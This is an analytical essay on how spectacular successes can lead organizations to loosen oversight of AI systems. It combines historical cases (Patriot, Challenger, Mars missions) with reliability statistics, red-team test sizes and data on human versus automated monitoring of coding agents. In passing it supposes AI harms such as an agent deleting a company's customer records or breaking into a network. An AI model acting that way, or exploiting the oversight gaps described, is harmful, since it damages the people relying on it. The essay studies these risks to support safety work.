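# How spectacular successes erode institutional caution about AI systems

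## The claim and how it can be tested

People who study accidents have long suspected that organizations grow careless when things go well. The claim about artificial intelligence is that a vivid success with an AI system causes an organization to check the system less, use it more widely and give less weight to rare disasters. The US Army's Patriot air defence system, which can fire without waiting for a human order, won fame in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Army psychologist Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, the Army then came to trust the system's automatic mode without good reason. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing their crews.

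The order of events fits the claim, but it is harder to establish whether the fame of 1991 helped cause the deaths of 2003. The same difficulty applies to every AI system with a past triumph.

### From success to accident

The claim has four steps, and any of them can fail. A success changes what people believe about a system, and those beliefs change the checks they run on it and the limits they put on its use. Looser checks and limits raise exposure, the number of chances for a harmful error to get through. Exposure sometimes leads to an accident, but often it does not.

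Starbuck and Milliken (1988) laid out most of this in *Challenger*, after the space shuttle of that name broke apart in 1986. They argued that past successes change how likely decision-makers think future success is. In their account, engineers and managers, whose goals partly differ, keep fine-tuning the operation based on experience, and this lowers the actual odds of success until a serious failure stops the fine-tuning.

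A spectacular success is a vivid, widely noticed result that people credit to an AI system, whether or not the system deserves the credit. Such a success can erode caution as long as people believe it happened. The Patriot missile system, for example, earned the nickname "Scudbuster" in 1991 for seeming to destroy Iraqi Scud missiles. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that later congressional and independent analyses concluded it may have missed every Scud it aimed at.

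The chain erodes institutional caution, meaning the checks, limits, testing time and spare capacity that an organization keeps against failures it has not yet seen. A hospital shows institutional caution if it still pays a radiologist to read every scan after its software has gone a year without a mistake. Oversight is the part of institutional caution that consists of human or automated checking of what an AI system does, with the power to stop it. A dashboard that nobody can act on is not oversight. Tail risk is the chance of a rare failure that does far more harm than ordinary errors, such as a programming agent deleting a company's customer records rather than writing clumsy code.

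If the claim is right, three things should change after a success:

- Oversight relaxes. People check less often, less closely or too late to stop anything.
- Deployment widens. The system gets more users and more tasks, some of them in settings where nobody has tested it.
- Tail risk loses weight in decisions. Planners drop the worst-case tests, release the reserve staff, or approve a new use without asking what the worst outcome would be.

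The last of these is partly a state of mind, so an outsider has to look for its traces in budgets and test plans.

The expected number of accidents is N × p × m, where N is the number of times an organization uses the system, p is the chance of a harmful error in any one use, and m is the share of those errors that the checks miss. Suppose an agency goes from 1,000 uses a month to 5,000, while its reviewers go from missing 10% of harmful errors to missing 30%. Neither change would necessarily seem reckless to the people making it, but together they raise expected accidents fifteenfold, even though the system is the same. To be as safe as before, the agency would need a system that makes harmful errors one fifteenth as often.

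### How the checks loosen

Several processes could connect the beliefs to the checks. One is the competency trap, in which good results with a familiar method lead an organization to keep using it and stop testing alternatives. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) gives the standard typewriter keyboard as an example. An office may be in the same trap if its first AI model drafts decent reports and it then gives that model every other writing job without trying anything else.

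People can also mistake luck for competence. A near miss is an event that would have been a disaster but for luck or a last remaining defence, as when a trading program sends out a ruinous order while the exchange happens to be closed. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, proposed that managers fail to learn from near misses, although organizations do seem to learn from obvious failures. Sociologists use the term "normalization of deviance" for cases where people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed it. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, passes on an example from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which companies let the unreliable output of language models trigger consequential actions, it mostly goes well, and they start to skip human review because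 "it worked last time".

Other processes are psychological and affect the person doing the checking. In automation complacency, people monitor an automated system less closely because it usually works. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, this happens when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention, as when a pilot busy with the radio stops scanning the autopilot's display. In approval fatigue, people who have seen many harmless requests start approving new ones without reading them. The AI developer Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users approved them without reading them.

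### One vivid success and many quiet ones

None of these processes obviously needs a spectacular success. Some may work better without one.

Drift is a gradual loosening of caution through steps that each look reasonable when taken. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces a case in which nothing spectacular happened until the end. The tail of the MD-80 airliner depends on a large screw that needs regular grease. In the mid-1960s the design's manufacturer recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval rose to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 a new schedule replaced flight hours with a calendar limit of eight months, which at Alaska Airlines came to about 2,550 hours. Nobody had broken a rule when, in 2000, the mechanism failed on Alaska Airlines Flight 261 and the aircraft fell into the Pacific.

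Dekker attributes this to an imbalance in feedback. An airline can immediately measure what it saves by greasing less often, but it has no way to measure the safety it gives up, and every uneventful landing seems to confirm that the last extension of the greasing interval was fine.

A vivid success probably affects beliefs differently from a series of quiet ones. Levitt and March note that people overestimate the probability of recent or striking events and are insensitive to sample size, so one famous result can change opinion about as much as a hundred routine ones. It also reaches ministers, generals, board members and customers who never see the routine results. We would therefore expect quiet successes to make people near the system less careful in their daily work, and a vivid one to lead senior people to make sudden decisions about where else to use the system.

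That division of labour is a guess. Starbuck and Milliken wrote about repeated successes and gradual acclimatization, and Dekker wrote about small steps, so this older work supports the claim better for a run of quiet successes than for a spectacular one. The Patriot case doesn't settle the matter, because the system was used in a famous war and then there was a long interval before the next.

### Other explanations for the same facts

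An organization that loosens its checks within a year of a spectacular success with an AI system might have done so anyway because of competition. Competition creates production pressure, meaning demands for speed, output or savings that conflict with safety work, such as a launch date that leaves two days for a two-week test. Dekker argues that scarcity and competition drive drift, while a run of good results only hides the loss of safety. In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a simulation based on the ideas of the safety scientist Jens Rasmussen, pressure for better performance pushes an organization towards the limit of safe operation. A simulation can only show that such pressure would be enough in principle, but *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. After Airbus announced a competing aircraft, Boeing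 chose to modify its old 737, with compromises that led to two crashes.

The effects of success and competition are hard to separate, because a spectacular success attracts customers, money and imitators. Some of the competitive pressure that follows is therefore a result of the success, and is part of the causal chain from success to weaker caution.

A kinder explanation is that the system got better and the trust was earned. An organization that never relaxed a check on an improving system would waste its reviewers' time on the wrong things. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among the company's own staff, its programming agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are consistent with earned trust, but also with the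 early stage of complacency, because success on hard tasks measures ordinary performance and provides little information about tail risk.

Leaders may also have made their decision before the success and then cited the success to justify it. According to Levitt and March, leaders tend to credit an organization's successes to their own actions, which makes a success a convenient argument for whatever they were already planning. The Patriot's history is consistent with this. Hawley recalls that some in the Army preferred the automatic mode before the system entered service in 1984. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the units sent to Iraq in 2003 expected missile attacks too heavy for slow human decisions.

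A success might also make an institution more careful, the reverse of what the claim predicts. An interceptor that hits its target is only good news for its owner, but an AI system that breaks into a well-defended computer network also shows its makers that they own something dangerous. The more impressive the result, the stronger the case for new limits. Levitt and March describe a more ordinary source of resistance, the people in most organizations who opposed the project or feel no responsibility for it, and whose presence restrains the euphoria.

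### Telling the explanations apart

Four kinds of evidence can help to separate these accounts, and they make different predictions about each.

| Explanation | Order of events | Similar organizations without the success | Reasons in documents | Checks against measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success eroded caution | Loosening follows the success | Keep their checks | The success stands in for test results | Checks fall faster |
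| Competition did it | Loosening follows rivals' moves | Loosen too | Speed, cost, rivals | Checks fall faster |
| Trust was earned | Loosening follows better test results | Loosen when their own systems improve | Test results for the use in question | Both fall together |
| Leaders had already decided | Plans predate the success | No clear prediction | Early drafts give other reasons | No clear prediction |
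| Success raised alarm | New limits follow the success | Add fewer limits | The success appears as a warning | Checks rise |

The order of events is the easiest to establish and can rule out a good deal. If the plan to drop a check existed before the success, the success didn't cause the plan, though it may have helped the plan win approval. Anthropic's study of its programming agent includes a small test based on timing. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic reasons that if better models were the whole cause, the length would have jumped with each new release, but it rose smoothly. The company suggests that experienced users were building trust, taking on more ambitious tasks and working with a better product. The smooth rise counts against capability as the only cause, but it doesn't distinguish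 well-founded trust from drift, which is also smooth.

Comparison with similar organizations is stronger evidence when it is available. Researchers have made such comparisons for space launches, where failures are hard to hide. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes one such study, by Vinit Desai and Peter Madsen, which also found that knowledge gained from success faded faster. Such studies rest on correlations, as *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* notes for some of the related work. The comparison is weaker still for AI because there are few leading developers and they all watch one another, so a spectacular success at one company may change beliefs at the company it is being compared with.

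Documents record the reasons people gave at the time. Barkett and colleagues propose reading the successive versions of AI companies' safety policies as a series. If the companies are learning, revisions should track new safety information; if deviance is becoming normal, they should track competitive events. This is a good test of a slightly different question, because revisions that follow a rival's product launch would support competition, rather than success, as the explanation. To test the role of success, a researcher would have to add the dates of the successes and see whether they explain anything further. Giving a reason also commits a company to little. The most useful document is therefore a precommitment, a rule adopted before a decision arises and meant to bind the organization when it does. If a company writes in January that it will not release a model that fails a certain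 test, and a celebrated model fails it in June, anyone can see from the January rule what the company thought caution required before the success.

The remaining comparison, between checks and risk, bears most directly on whether trust was earned. It requires counting interruptions as well as approvals. In the Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, which suggests that many had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, rather than simply relaxing their oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much. These reasons are better evidence that users were paying attention to the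 work than that they were watching for disaster.

Oversight can get stronger even when human approvals fall sharply. In 2026, Anthropic tested this by inserting one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. In the terms used above, m was about 86% for people and 11% for the checker. Anthropic was testing its own product on planted commands, and a single checker used by everyone may miss the same unusual error in every session. Still, counting human approvals to measure caution would have made the stronger oversight look weaker here.

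Barkett and colleagues concede that the signs they find in AI companies fit both learning and decay, and that "consistency is not proof". The full record of a drift usually becomes available only after the disaster. Before then, an organization can count its ordinary errors and see whether they are falling as fast as its checks are. For a failure that might happen once in a hundred thousand uses, it usually has no such count and knows only that no disaster has happened so far.

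## What a clean record can and cannot show about rare disasters

That no disaster has happened so far is still evidence, and anyone can calculate roughly how much. Suppose a system fails on any one task with probability p, and that the tasks are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of n tasks without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of p if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives solves

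(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 1,000 clean tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the organization should expect 3,000 failures in its next million tasks. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule of three to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations without deaths or complications. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) wrote that if n patients have taken a drug without a severe reaction, three reactions among the next n would be quite possible.

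The rule gives an upper bound, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who use it as a best guess will be too pessimistic. A system with a 0.07% failure rate would complete 1,000 tasks without a failure about half the time, and a perfect system always would. But if one failure costs as much as a thousand successful tasks earn, the system makes money at a failure rate of 0.07% and loses it at 0.3%, and 1,000 clean tasks are too few to tell those rates apart.

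### Twenty-four shuttle flights

The space shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident in January 1986. For that record, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 12.5% on the chance of a loss per flight. The exact formula, which is more accurate for so few flights, gives just under 12%.

Nobody at NASA thought the risk was that high. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, collected estimates of the risk in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that on management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

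The 24 flights could not settle this disagreement. The chance of 24 clean flights was 79% on the engineers' figure and nearly 100% on management's, so the record favoured management by only about 1.3 to 1. The loss of Challenger was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure. The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, with two losses, or about 1 in 68. If management had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. NASA redesigned the boosters after 1986, so the flights did not all test the same design, but the engineers' figure was clearly much closer.

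Better evidence was available before the accident. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, that special care might get it below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that engineering judgment should replace numerical probabilities for crewed flights. Feynman thought it inconsistent of them to also cite the history of success in such flights. The shuttle's own flights had also produced warnings, such as eroded booster seals, that a count of losses leaves out.

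### What one brilliant result is worth

A single spectacular success is a much shorter record than 24 flights. Under Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much likelier it is under one than under the other. Suppose a ministry thinks an AI system is equally likely to be 99% or 99.9% reliable, and the system then has one spectacular success. That success is only 1.009 times as likely if the system is 99.9% reliable (0.999 / 0.99), so the ministry's confidence in the higher figure should rise from 50% to 50.2%.

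If one AI system fails about ten times in 1,000 tasks and another fails about once, the difference matters in practice, but a clean record is slow to show which system produced it. Starting from even odds, it would take about 330 successes in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the more reliable system. A single failure is ten times as likely from the worse system, so it would cancel the evidence from about 250 successes.

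The brilliant result is strong evidence of what the system can do. Suppose a system without real ability would solve a certain problem by luck once in 10,000 attempts, while a capable one would solve it half the time. One solution then favours real ability by 5,000 to 1. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same distinction about harmful behaviour, arguing that a harmful output that testers can reproduce is powerful evidence that a model is capable of it, whereas a run of harmless outputs is very weak evidence that it is not. An army that sees an interceptor destroy a missile learns that it can hit missiles, but almost nothing about how often it will fire on a friendly aircraft. Because the evidence of ability is so strong, it seems easy to mistake it for evidence of safety.

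Clean records still have some value, and Kaur argues against critics who dismiss safety tests altogether. For example, a model might give no harmful answers to a test set of 520 prompts designed to provoke them. If its harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, that result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. If the rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, the factor is about 1.03. The table gives Kaur's figures for how often models with different true failure rates would pass a test with no failures.

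| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so these tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Higher stakes also require more evidence. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs 915 clean tests to distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate, and about 92,000 to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that.

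### Why the sums are harder for AI

These calculations assume that the same system keeps doing the same kind of work. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says that for cars this means the vehicle, its environment and the pattern of driving all stay the same. AI developers break this assumption whenever they replace a model. If an office has 1,000 clean tasks from the old version and ten from the new one, and counts only those ten, the upper bound on the new version's failure rate is about 26%. That is too pessimistic if the two versions are similar, but how much the old record should count is a matter of judgment. A message in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion describes the same problem in aviation, where most large airliners have turned out to be safe but regulators have to decide in advance whether a new type is one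 of the rare exceptions.

A clean result on one kind of task or input also puts no limit on failures with another kind unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two well-known sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and 0.06 against the real queries. This gap does not by itself discredit the tests, because they are meant to imitate attackers, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is more careful than usual about its own clean result. Its evaluation method produced no false alarms in 20 cases, and the paper reports this as an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, with no guarantee for kinds of case the method has not seen.

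A failure rate is less useful when an attacker is looking for failures. If one request in a million gets a harmful answer, ordinary users may never send that request, but an attacker can search for it and then send it repeatedly. The risk also depends on how much progress attackers keep after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps. Evaluators let an AI agent try each step ten times, and it fails every time. They want to be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is no more than 1%. The 40 failed tries give that assurance for up to 169 further tries in deployment if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent does no better at any step in deployment than it did in the test,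 which the test cannot check.

Failures can also be correlated. Test prompts often come in families of near-copies, so a model that handles one will probably handle the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 153 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

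Correlation matters even more when an organization runs many copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 human clerks each have a 0.1% chance of making a serious blunder on any day. Their employer will see about one blunder a day and will plan for it. A thousand copies of a single model could have the same average rate but go almost three years without a blunder, then make a thousand on the same morning. Because the copies share their flaws, 999 clean days count as only 999 trials, which puts the upper bound on the daily blunder rate at 0.3%. A manager who counted every copy separately would mistakenly claim nearly a million clean trials and a bound of 3 in a million.

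These calculations count only the failures that somebody notices. If checkers catch a fraction d of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean tasks becomes about 3/(n × d). If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the upper bound after 1,000 apparently clean tasks is about 2.2%, about seven times the figure that the rule of three gives.

### Learning about risk by experience

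Few organizations do this arithmetic before they relax a check. They rely on people's sense of how dangerous a system is, which comes largely from using it. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested how experience affects that sense. In the study, 100 students in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unmarked buttons and could click them as often as they liked to sample the payouts before choosing.

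In the problem most like a disaster, one option was a sure loss of 3 points and the other was a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

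One reason is that people stopped sampling early. Students typically clicked about 15 times per problem across both buttons, and in 78% of their samples the rare event appeared less often than its true odds implied. As Erev explains in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, most samples of 13 or fewer draws will not contain an event that has a 5% chance on each draw.

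Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error does not fully explain the effect. If it did, the effect might not be psychological. The students could have reasoned well from unlucky samples, and the remedy would be to tell people the true odds. An experiment in Erev's review supports Barron and Ursino. Participants chose between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and they knew these odds from the start. At first about half took the certain loss, but after five rounds in which they saw the results of their choices, 65% were gambling. Both options had the same average loss, so neither choice was a mistake, but ignorance of the odds can't explain the change.

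Later studies have found smaller gaps than the first one. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports an average gap of 18.7 percentage points for choices between a risky option and a safe one, and 13.3 points for probabilities of 5% or lower. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, and "rare" in this research usually means a probability under 20%. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* adds that researchers have mostly studied rare outcomes and extreme outcomes separately, whereas a disaster is both. It would still be surprising if managers gave more weight to a 1-in-100,000 event that none of them had experienced than students gave to a 1-in-10 event that some of them had.

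### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

Sometimes a clean record is long enough to justify relaxing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes p about 0.0000000109 per mile. Dividing 3 by p shows that the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

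Google's test cars had then covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, has since run cars with no human driver, and in their first million miles it counted two collisions serious enough for a police report (Waymo, 2023). By October 2023 these cars had driven 7.14 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with 0.41 injury crashes per million miles (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*). That is about three crashes, so the rate was still very uncertain. The total had passed 127 million miles by the end of September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) and stood at 271.3 million by June 2026. At the four million miles a week that EVwire reports, it would have passed 275 million in July.

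The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. They also show 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo made the comparison itself, but the crashes come from reports that federal rules require, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Its methods match those of a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Outsiders can't repeat the analysis for Waymo's competitors because, as IIHS notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies must report their crashes but not their miles.

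Waymo's record does not yet show whether its cars reduce deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison and doesn't list deaths separately. The fall in serious crashes is a good but indirect reason to expect fewer deaths. The results for single cities are weaker still. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so luck could easily explain the result.

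The mileage also covers only surface streets in cities without much snow, and it combines every version of the software. Waymo does not rely on it to approve new versions, which have to meet separate safety criteria before release. Waiting for certainty would also have a downside. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The record is least informative about a failure that the whole fleet would share, such as a faulty software update, because each update counts as one trial however many miles the cars drive afterwards.

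## What organizations learn from their successes

Waymo learns from its record by calculating crashes per mile. Most organizations learn from success less formally, by repeating whatever seemed to produce it. According to Levitt and March, they turn history into routines, including shared beliefs as well as rules and procedures, and pass these on to people who did not experience that history. Someone who joins a law firm a year after its AI system had a great success learns that contracts go through the system, but may not hear that a senior partner read every page the first time.

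Levitt and March add that organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. They will therefore learn much the same lesson from a project that barely succeeded as from one that succeeded comfortably.

### How practice hides a better method

What closes the competency trap is practice, which improves the familiar method and not its rivals. Levitt and March cite research on aircraft factories in the 1930s and 1940s, which found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as the factory built more of them, roughly according to

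C_n = C_1 × n^(−a)

Here C_1 is the cost of the first airframe, C_n is the cost of the nth, and a measures how fast the factory learns.

Suppose an office's first report with its AI system took ten hours of prompting, checking and correcting, and that a first report with a rival system would take eight. If the learning exponent a is 0.2 for both, the rival takes 20% less time at every level of experience. But the office has already written 100 reports with its familiar system and now needs only about four hours for each. It tries the rival on ten reports, which take about six hours each on average, and reasonably concludes that the rival is 50% slower. If the office had persisted, the rival would have become the faster system at about the 49th report, and the office would have recovered the time lost at the start after about 170 reports.

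Nobody in this example is careless. According to Levitt and March, the trap is less likely if the new method is much better or if people learn it quickly. It is more likely if they choose between methods quickly, so an office that decides after ten reports is at greater risk than one that waits for 200.

Success affects caution indirectly, through what Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, call learning substitution. When one part of an organization adapts successfully, the other parts are under less pressure to adapt, and their skills fall behind. An office whose AI system keeps improving has little reason to train its reviewers or to rehearse working without the system. The backup procedure may still be in the manual, but staff will be slow and make many mistakes the first time they have to use it.

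Levinthal and March also argue that learners tend to overlook the distant future, distant places and failures. A rare disaster is a failure that probably lies years ahead or has so far happened only to someone else.

### Credit for luck

A success usually has several causes, and the people involved have some freedom in how they explain it. Psychologists have found that people tend to credit their successes to their own effort and ability and to blame their failures on circumstances. They therefore tend to treat a good result as evidence of their competence even when its cause is uncertain.

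Francesca Gino and Gary Pisano argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011 that three obstacles keep people from learning from success. People credit their own talent and strategy rather than luck or circumstances, they become overconfident, and they fail to ask why things went well. According to *Why Success Breeds Failure*, a CBS News summary of their argument, people who fail ask what went wrong, while people who succeed conclude that they were right and can do it again.

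NASA investigated the loss of foam insulation from its shuttles much more thoroughly after a disaster than after a successful flight. In 2002, Atlantis lost a piece of foam during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated only minimally. A few months later, another loss of foam led to the destruction of Columbia and the deaths of its crew. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, investigators then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Most of what they wanted to know about foam would have been just as useful after the Atlantis flight.

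Levitt and March use "superstitious learning" to describe cases where people are convinced they have learned from experience but are wrong about what caused the outcome. In very good times almost any routine leads to success, so people credit whatever they were doing. AI users are probably vulnerable to this because the models keep improving. An office that halves its reviews in the month a better model arrives may well see its errors fall and conclude that the reviews were useless.

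Promotion can spread the same mistake. Suppose 500 managers test their AI systems thoroughly before each launch and earn a steady profit. Another 500 skip the tests and earn twice as much, but each has a 10% chance of a serious accident every year. After three years, about 365 of the managers who skipped tests will have had no accident. If the company then promotes its 100 most profitable managers, all of them will come from this group, and about ten will have an accident in the following year if they carry on as before. Levitt and March argue that promotion on results gives executives a partly superstitious confidence in their ability to control risk. Levinthal and March note that success also gives power to the managers associated with it, and that this power tends to linger.

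Outsiders may also draw the wrong lesson from a success. *When Imitating Successful Others Fails* proposes that the people who do best at risky decisions have mostly taken unusual risks and been lucky, and that their example encourages others to gamble. Organizations don't seem to correct for this by studying failures as closely. A lecture slide from NYU Stern, *Success and failure in behavioral learning*, cites research in which firms imitated behaviour that had led to success but did not avoid behaviour that had led to failure.

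How much of organizational success is due to luck is debatable. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues that random variation can explain several important patterns in management, including some that researchers had attributed to systematic causes. A company that asks why its AI project worked should at least consider luck. According to NC State's summary, Gino and Pisano advise organizations to work out which causes of a success they can control, and to keep experimenting even when nothing is wrong.

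### Trimming until something breaks

Engineers build in safety margins because they don't know exactly what a system will have to withstand. After a run of successes, people take the clean record as proof that the margin is larger than necessary, and they trim it a little. This begins the fine-tuning that Starbuck and Milliken described in the Challenger case. If the next attempt succeeds, people have a longer record and a reason to trim again.

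Rising targets make the process worse. Levitt and March point out that organizations commonly base their targets on past achievement. If an AI system helps a claims department settle 1,000 claims a week, 1,000 becomes normal and managers start asking for 1,100. An obvious way to free up the extra hours is to cut the time reviewers spend on claims that turn out to be fine.

Whether fine-tuning is a mistake depends on how one success affects the odds of the next. Starbuck and Milliken set out three theories:

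- Success changes nothing. The odds are the same next time, as with a tossed coin.
- Success makes further success more likely, because people have gained skill and knowledge.
- Success makes further success less likely, because people grow complacent or cut back the effort that produced it.

How much an organization learns from success could change over time. A new team probably learns a great deal from its first dozen successes and very little from its thousandth, by which time it is much more tempted to trim precautions.

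Trimming checks could make serious failures more likely without anyone making an obviously reckless decision. Suppose an organization gives an AI system tasks in batches of 100, and one task in 10,000 initially ends in a serious failure. After every clean batch, managers drop one check, which doubles the failure rate. The chance of getting through the first six batches without a failure is about 53%. By the seventh batch, the failure rate is 64 times its initial level, or 0.64% per task.

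At that point the managers have seen 600 tasks without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, which is lower than the true rate for the next batch. The arithmetic is correct, but most of the record dates from when the organization had more checks. Each cut in checks in effect starts a new record, as replacing the model does, and a manager who allowed for that would have only 100 tasks of evidence at a time.

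In this example, the doubling makes a failure almost certain eventually. Real organizations can stop removing checks, and some of the checks they remove were useless, but the theory gives no way to identify those in advance.

### Two spacecraft for the price of one

NASA's Mars programme in the 1990s is a well-known example of cutting back after success, although the dates complicate it. Daniel Goldin took charge of NASA in 1992 and wanted to fly many small missions instead of a few large ones, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". Mars Pathfinder seemed to prove him right. It landed on airbags on 4 July 1997 and released a small rover, for a fraction of the cost of the 1976 Viking landings.

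The next two missions, an orbiter and a lander, together cost about $193 million to develop, roughly what NASA had spent developing Pathfinder and its rover alone. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the missions, assigned a small team to supervise the contractor, Lockheed Martin. Much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week.

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander in 1999. In September, the orbiter flew far too low over the planet. Lockheed Martin's software had reported the force of the thruster firings in imperial units, but the navigators' software treated the figures as metric, so every firing appeared less than a quarter as strong as it was. In December, the lander probably shut off its engines about 40 metres above the ground, because its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown. Engineers had run a test that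 might have exposed this fault, but they had wired the leg sensors incorrectly. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat that part of the test.

An independent assessment team under Thomas Young, a veteran of the Viking landings, reported in March 2000 that the two missions had been underfunded by at least 30%. NASA had fixed the cost, the schedule, the scientific goals and the launch rocket, so the project could vary only the risk. The team also blamed inexperienced management, thin staffing, inadequate testing and poor communication. Officials at NASA headquarters thought they were setting objectives, while managers at JPL took them as non-negotiable orders. The team still thought "faster, better, cheaper" could work if NASA applied it properly.

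Although all of this looks like fine-tuning, Pathfinder's success cannot have caused the original shortage, because NASA set the budget for the two missions around 1995, about two years before Pathfinder landed. The success could have mattered later, since NASA had 17 months between the landing and the orbiter's launch to add money and people, and Pathfinder must have made it harder to argue that cheap missions were unsafe. That is plausible, but the evidence that the missions lacked money is much stronger than the evidence about why nobody fixed the problem.

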